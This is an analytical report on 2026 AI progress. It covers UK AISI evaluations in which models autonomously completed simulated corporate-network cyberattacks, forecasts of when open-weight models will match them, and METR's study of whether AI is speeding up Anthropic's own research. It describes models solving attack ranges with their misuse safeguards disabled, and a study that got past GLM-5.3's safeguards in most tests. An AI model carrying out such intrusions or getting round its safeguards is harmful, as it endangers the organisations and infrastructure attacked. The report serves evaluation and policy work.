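In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, Ben Dewar-Powell, AISI's head of information security, identifies the automation of entire attacks, rather than parts of them, as the important change. Suppose an attack takes an expert 20 hours and AI can do 19 of them. Each expert can then carry out 20 times as many attacks, but the total still depends on the number of experts. Once AI can do the last hour too, the supply of computing power becomes the limit, and the attacker no longer has to be an expert.

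AI models can score well on separate skills long before they can carry out a complete cyberattack. No model completed an expert-level narrow task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of these tasks and became the first model to complete a cyber range.

That range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

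| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Tested by May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |

The last two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos was better at this range, because a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in the next. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

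GPT-5.5 was much more reliable at individual skills than at a complete operation. It completed five of the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt but failed at The Last Ones seven times out of ten. The chance of completing a series of independent steps is the product of the chances of completing each one, so finishing 32 such steps three times in ten requires about 96% reliability at each step.

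### What the earlier trends implied

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. These task lengths are time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% success rate and with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The table extends both trends from that point.

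| Doubling time | Horizon in April 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 minutes | 1 hour | January 2029 |
| 4.7 months | 40 minutes | 2.5 hours | September 2027 |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The table's starting horizon is a little low because Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best cyber model at the time. Doubling that horizon would move the faster trend's date up to April 2027, still a year after Mythos Preview completed these tasks.

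Six tasks are a small sample, though. A model that can complete only 61% of tasks of that length would have about a 5% chance of completing six chosen at random. AISI had also timed people on only a few of the longest tasks and relied mostly on experts' estimates for the rest. It therefore could not say exactly how far above the trend the new models were.

### Jump or continuation

If Mythos Preview's horizon was eight hours, it was about 17 months ahead of the faster trend. That is too small a lead to count as even a moderate discontinuity under the AI Impacts standard, which required more than ten years. But at this rate of growth, a 17-month lead means defenders have to deal with a system that can complete tasks twelve times as long as expected from the trend.

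Whether Mythos Preview broke from the trend also depends on which skills are tested. On METR's software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, which is hardly a break. The rise was steeper on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview in April, and 171 for the best models in October. The top score therefore rose six points in the six months after April. At that pace, the eight-point rise from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview would have taken eight months. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

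For cyber tasks, "jump" seems the better description. Two companies' models broke the trend in the same month, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was a single break or the start of a faster trend, but later results fit a faster trend better.

The computing allowed per attempt matters as much as the choice of test. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study in which using five times as many tokens raised a 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus found that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this increase equals about ten months of progress.

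AISI keeps its token cap low so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed cap understates their improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends plotting success against compute instead of reporting a single score.

### The range that was meant to last

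AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two of that year's models had solved it.

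| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

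The success rate jumps from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, partly because each attempt is scored only as a pass or a fail. This scoring also hides later improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, but the success rate could not rise above 100% to reflect this.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens. Its fastest run cost about $50, which would buy roughly 22 million tokens at the same price per token. If AISI had applied the 2.5-million-token cap from its narrow tasks, it would have recorded no successes and concluded that its forecast was still accurate.

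cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI watched the network and responded. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. Help Net Security adds that one Windows security feature was switched off for technical reasons, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also arranged for the models' safeguards against misuse to be disabled.

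Other differences make real networks easier to attack. They often contain old equipment that nobody has updated in years. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British networks unaided, but says the test does not prove they could get past a capable security team.

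Active defenders could move the threshold a long way. If they have a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of 32 steps, an attacker who never makes a technical mistake reaches the end only 19% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, that falls to 3%. Response time also matters, since a team that takes a full day to respond would be in time to interrupt GPT-6 Astra's median run but not GPT-6.2 Astra's. Many simultaneous attacks could also overwhelm a human team, much as a large salvo overwhelms a ship's missile defence.

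AI can help with both detection and speed, and it can remove weaknesses before anyone attacks. In a DARPA contest, finalists' AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 of them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports. The detection rate was 37% a year earlier. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

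A flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it and each organisation installs the fix. The Independent reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, warned at an industry event that AI would reveal more weaknesses than people could deal with. The NCSC now proposes using some AI agents to look for weaknesses and others to defend in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns that the wrong automatic response could do as much damage as the attack, for example in a hospital. AISI's published results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy did not involve an AI defender, so they cannot be used to estimate how far one would raise the threshold.

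### Forecasting the date of wide availability

The companies behind the strongest closed models can monitor users, block requests and withdraw access. They lose that control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. So a forecaster needs a second date, when an open model first has the capability:

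date of wide availability = date of the first closed model + lag

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that open models lag the best closed models by six to seven months. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). That put it about level with the best closed models of March or April. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with the same lag, an open model could match it on Zero Energy in March or April 2027.

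This lag depends on when it is measured. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, it was only four to five months behind on the same index. The gap then grew by a month every month because no better open model replaced it. Measuring the lag from release to release is better for this forecast, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does so for earlier models.

| Estimate of the lag | Months | Open model equal to GPT-6 Astra |
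|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for GLM-5.3 | About 4 | January 2027 |
| AISI, for open models of spring and summer 2026 | 4 to 7 | January to April 2027 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | March to April 2027 |
| AISI, for open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | March to July 2027 |

The later dates look more likely for complete attacks. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks but by nearly seven on ranges, although it tested fewer ranges than tasks. GLM-5.3 shows a similar pattern. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, close to Mythos's 14%. But it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios set by the security firm Irregular,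 while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

A sudden advance at the frontier can also lengthen the time open models take to catch up. In July AISI warned that its estimate of this lag might not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. Six months after Mythos Preview's release, the best open model was still five points below it on Epoch's index, although Anthropic already regarded GLM-5.3 as comparable.

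The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's sometime in 2027. Every date in the table falls within that year, and doubling Epoch's lag would still give a date in 2027.

In November 2026 the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expected the damage to come from old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, rather than from a new kind of attack.

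## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts for coding and cyberattacks extend trends driven mostly by human researchers with growing budgets. If AI systems take over part of that research, the doubling times shorten and the forecast dates move earlier. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators tried to measure whether this had begun.

### When each gain brings the next one sooner

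AI research gets harder as it goes on, because researchers find the easy improvements first. But a better AI can also do research faster. Suppose that whenever the total research a company has ever done doubles, the efficiency of its software doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the software's efficiency. Then

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1 ÷ r) ÷ 2

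The numerator is how many times more research each doubling takes than the last, and the 2 is how many times faster the researchers have become. They cancel out when r is 1. The table is based on a first doubling that takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 7.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
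| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, much as a chain reaction grows once k passes 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

This simple version leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research includes them in a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

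pace of progress = research labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, so r must exceed 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating. This threshold is lower if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. The simple version ignores that training runs can take months and that people still do some of the work. r may also fall as good ideas run out.

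A measured speed-up does not prove that r is above the threshold. If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, progress would be twice as fast but would not keep accelerating.

### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, a generation of improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024. The framework required OpenAI to protect a model at the High level with strong security, and to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

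Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 defined a "dramatic acceleration" as making two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Once a model crossed that threshold, the policy required security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it.

In August 2026, Anthropic was still using a twofold speed-up as its benchmark. It said in its public risk report that month that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its models were becoming too capable for its tests of research tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true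 figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

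In May 2026 METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked that AI might speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, computing use, staff numbers and the amount of code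 written.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main findings, including this caveat.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
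| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thought other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025.

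It also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in ideas, chips or data. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

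Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason to keep a training method secret, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for a number close to a safety threshold.

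The choice of baseline matters for that threshold. METR compared Anthropic's pace with 2024 and 2025, whereas the 2025 policy used the average for 2018 to 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was 20% slower than the older average, a 1.9-fold speed-up over METR's baseline is only a 1.5-fold speed-up over the policy's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nonetheless read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

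### The index behind the estimate

The most precise figure in METR's public report comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the index to combine many benchmarks, because any single one becomes useless once models score close to 100%. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The formula for the expected score is

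score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests.

The size of a point depends on the index's formula, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, not necessarily twice as much useful work. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. If the rule applies to Anthropic's version of the index, the horizon's doubling time would fall from about four months to two.

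In an early test of this link, predictions based on the index were too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's scores to predict that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around six hours. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours. The 50% figure was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, but the 80% figure was well within it, so the index probably overstated how much better Mythos Preview was at long tasks.

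The index can also rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures had accelerated. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

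### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

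The public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models rise too steeply to fit that pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and preferred a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay also suggests that two of the unreleased points may be versions of models already on the graph, in which case the new trend rests on fewer independent models than it seems to.

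The next table shows how much these readings matter for a threshold 60 points away. It assumes an old rate of 15 points a year and a jump of eight points.

| Reading of the data | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 years |
| One jump, then the old rate | 3.5 years |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 2.1 years |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old rate | 2.1 years |

A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the rate has changed, but has little to gain from deciding between the last two readings.

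### How much faster are the researchers?

The most direct way to measure the effect of AI is an experiment in which some people work without it. METR tried this with software developers, but in February 2026 it said its latest results were hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the AI ran.

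Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. People surveyed by METR estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 for March 2025 and by 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew from earlier studies that people tend to overestimate the benefit. At Anthropic, users of the best internal model said in October 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

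Code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as before AI, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. In one of his cases, code cannot replace other kinds of work. Researchers in that case write code at least 23 times as fast and spend the time they save on other work, which makes them 2.75 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his argument.

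These figures don't measure the pace of progress, which also depends on chips for experiments. The table shows the results of putting the figures into Greenblatt's formula, with research computing held fixed.

| Source | Increase in researchers' output | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2026 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Kwa's case, from Anthropic's code | 2.75 times | 1.7 times |
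| Average in an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic's internal polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

By this formula, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace through labour alone. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Redwood Research judged a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely. If METR's estimate of the pace is right, either researchers had become much more productive by October or something else contributed.

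### More chips

Besides AI, computing power is the most obvious contributor to the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. But a company also uses chips to test ideas before it trains a model. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half.

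The argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on a published record of its computing. The two estimates also measure somewhat different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, neither contribution would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's division is still more useful to a regulator, because a limit on research computing would slow progress even if nobody could limit how researchers used AI.

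Naam cites a similar analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with its rivals. This could help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's own explanations are that its data may understate how good Anthropic's early models were, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

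### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in pretraining, the main stage of a model's training. The last column of the table converts each figure into the typical (geometric average) probability that a model gave to the correct next token.

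| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says he does not know which abilities to expect at 0.70. He wants AI companies to agree on levels of loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better.

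The factor of seven exaggerates the change in OpenAI's long-run pace, because the earlier period was unusually slow. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Since GPT-4, the loss has fallen to 0.76, an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is about twice the rate of the first line.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break without any help from AI. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and had plenty of unused computing to spend. OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only to a smaller extent to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

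Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not account for this. If a new tokenizer uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text, an equally good model's loss per token is 11% higher. The change could hide some progress around 2024, but it cannot explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The test also uses only a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

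The loss barely moved while OpenAI was developing reasoning models, which greatly improved what its systems could do. In 2026 the loss broke from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index for the whole industry did not. In December METR's researchers hypothesized that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

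### Comparing AI with people at the same cost

A company that wants faster research can spend money on people or on AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare the two as spending rises. One is the expenditure horizon, the budget up to which AI does better than people would with the same money.

Suppose a company wants to make a program run faster. AI achieves a 30% improvement for $100 but can't improve the program further, however much more the company spends. People need $5,000 to reach 30% and $50,000 to reach 60%, so the expenditure horizon is $5,000. If a later model could reach 60% before stalling, the horizon would rise to $50,000.

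This measure reflects how well a model uses a large budget, unlike a test with a fixed token limit. It also shows why AI can help greatly with small experiments while people still lead large projects. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

### Forecasters and sceptics

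METR's finding surprised several people who had studied the question closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their earlier view was reasonable, because even doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by less than 50% if computing power stays fixed. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

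Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google support the opposite conclusion, because they show AI failing at real research tasks far more often than benchmarks suggest. Both findings can be true, since METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and the index may exaggerate progress because its tests are easy to check.

Other sceptics accept that AI companies are moving faster but expect institutions to limit how fast other fields change. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a better model does little to shorten that work. This argument applies less to AI research, where the company that builds a model can start using it months before anyone else.
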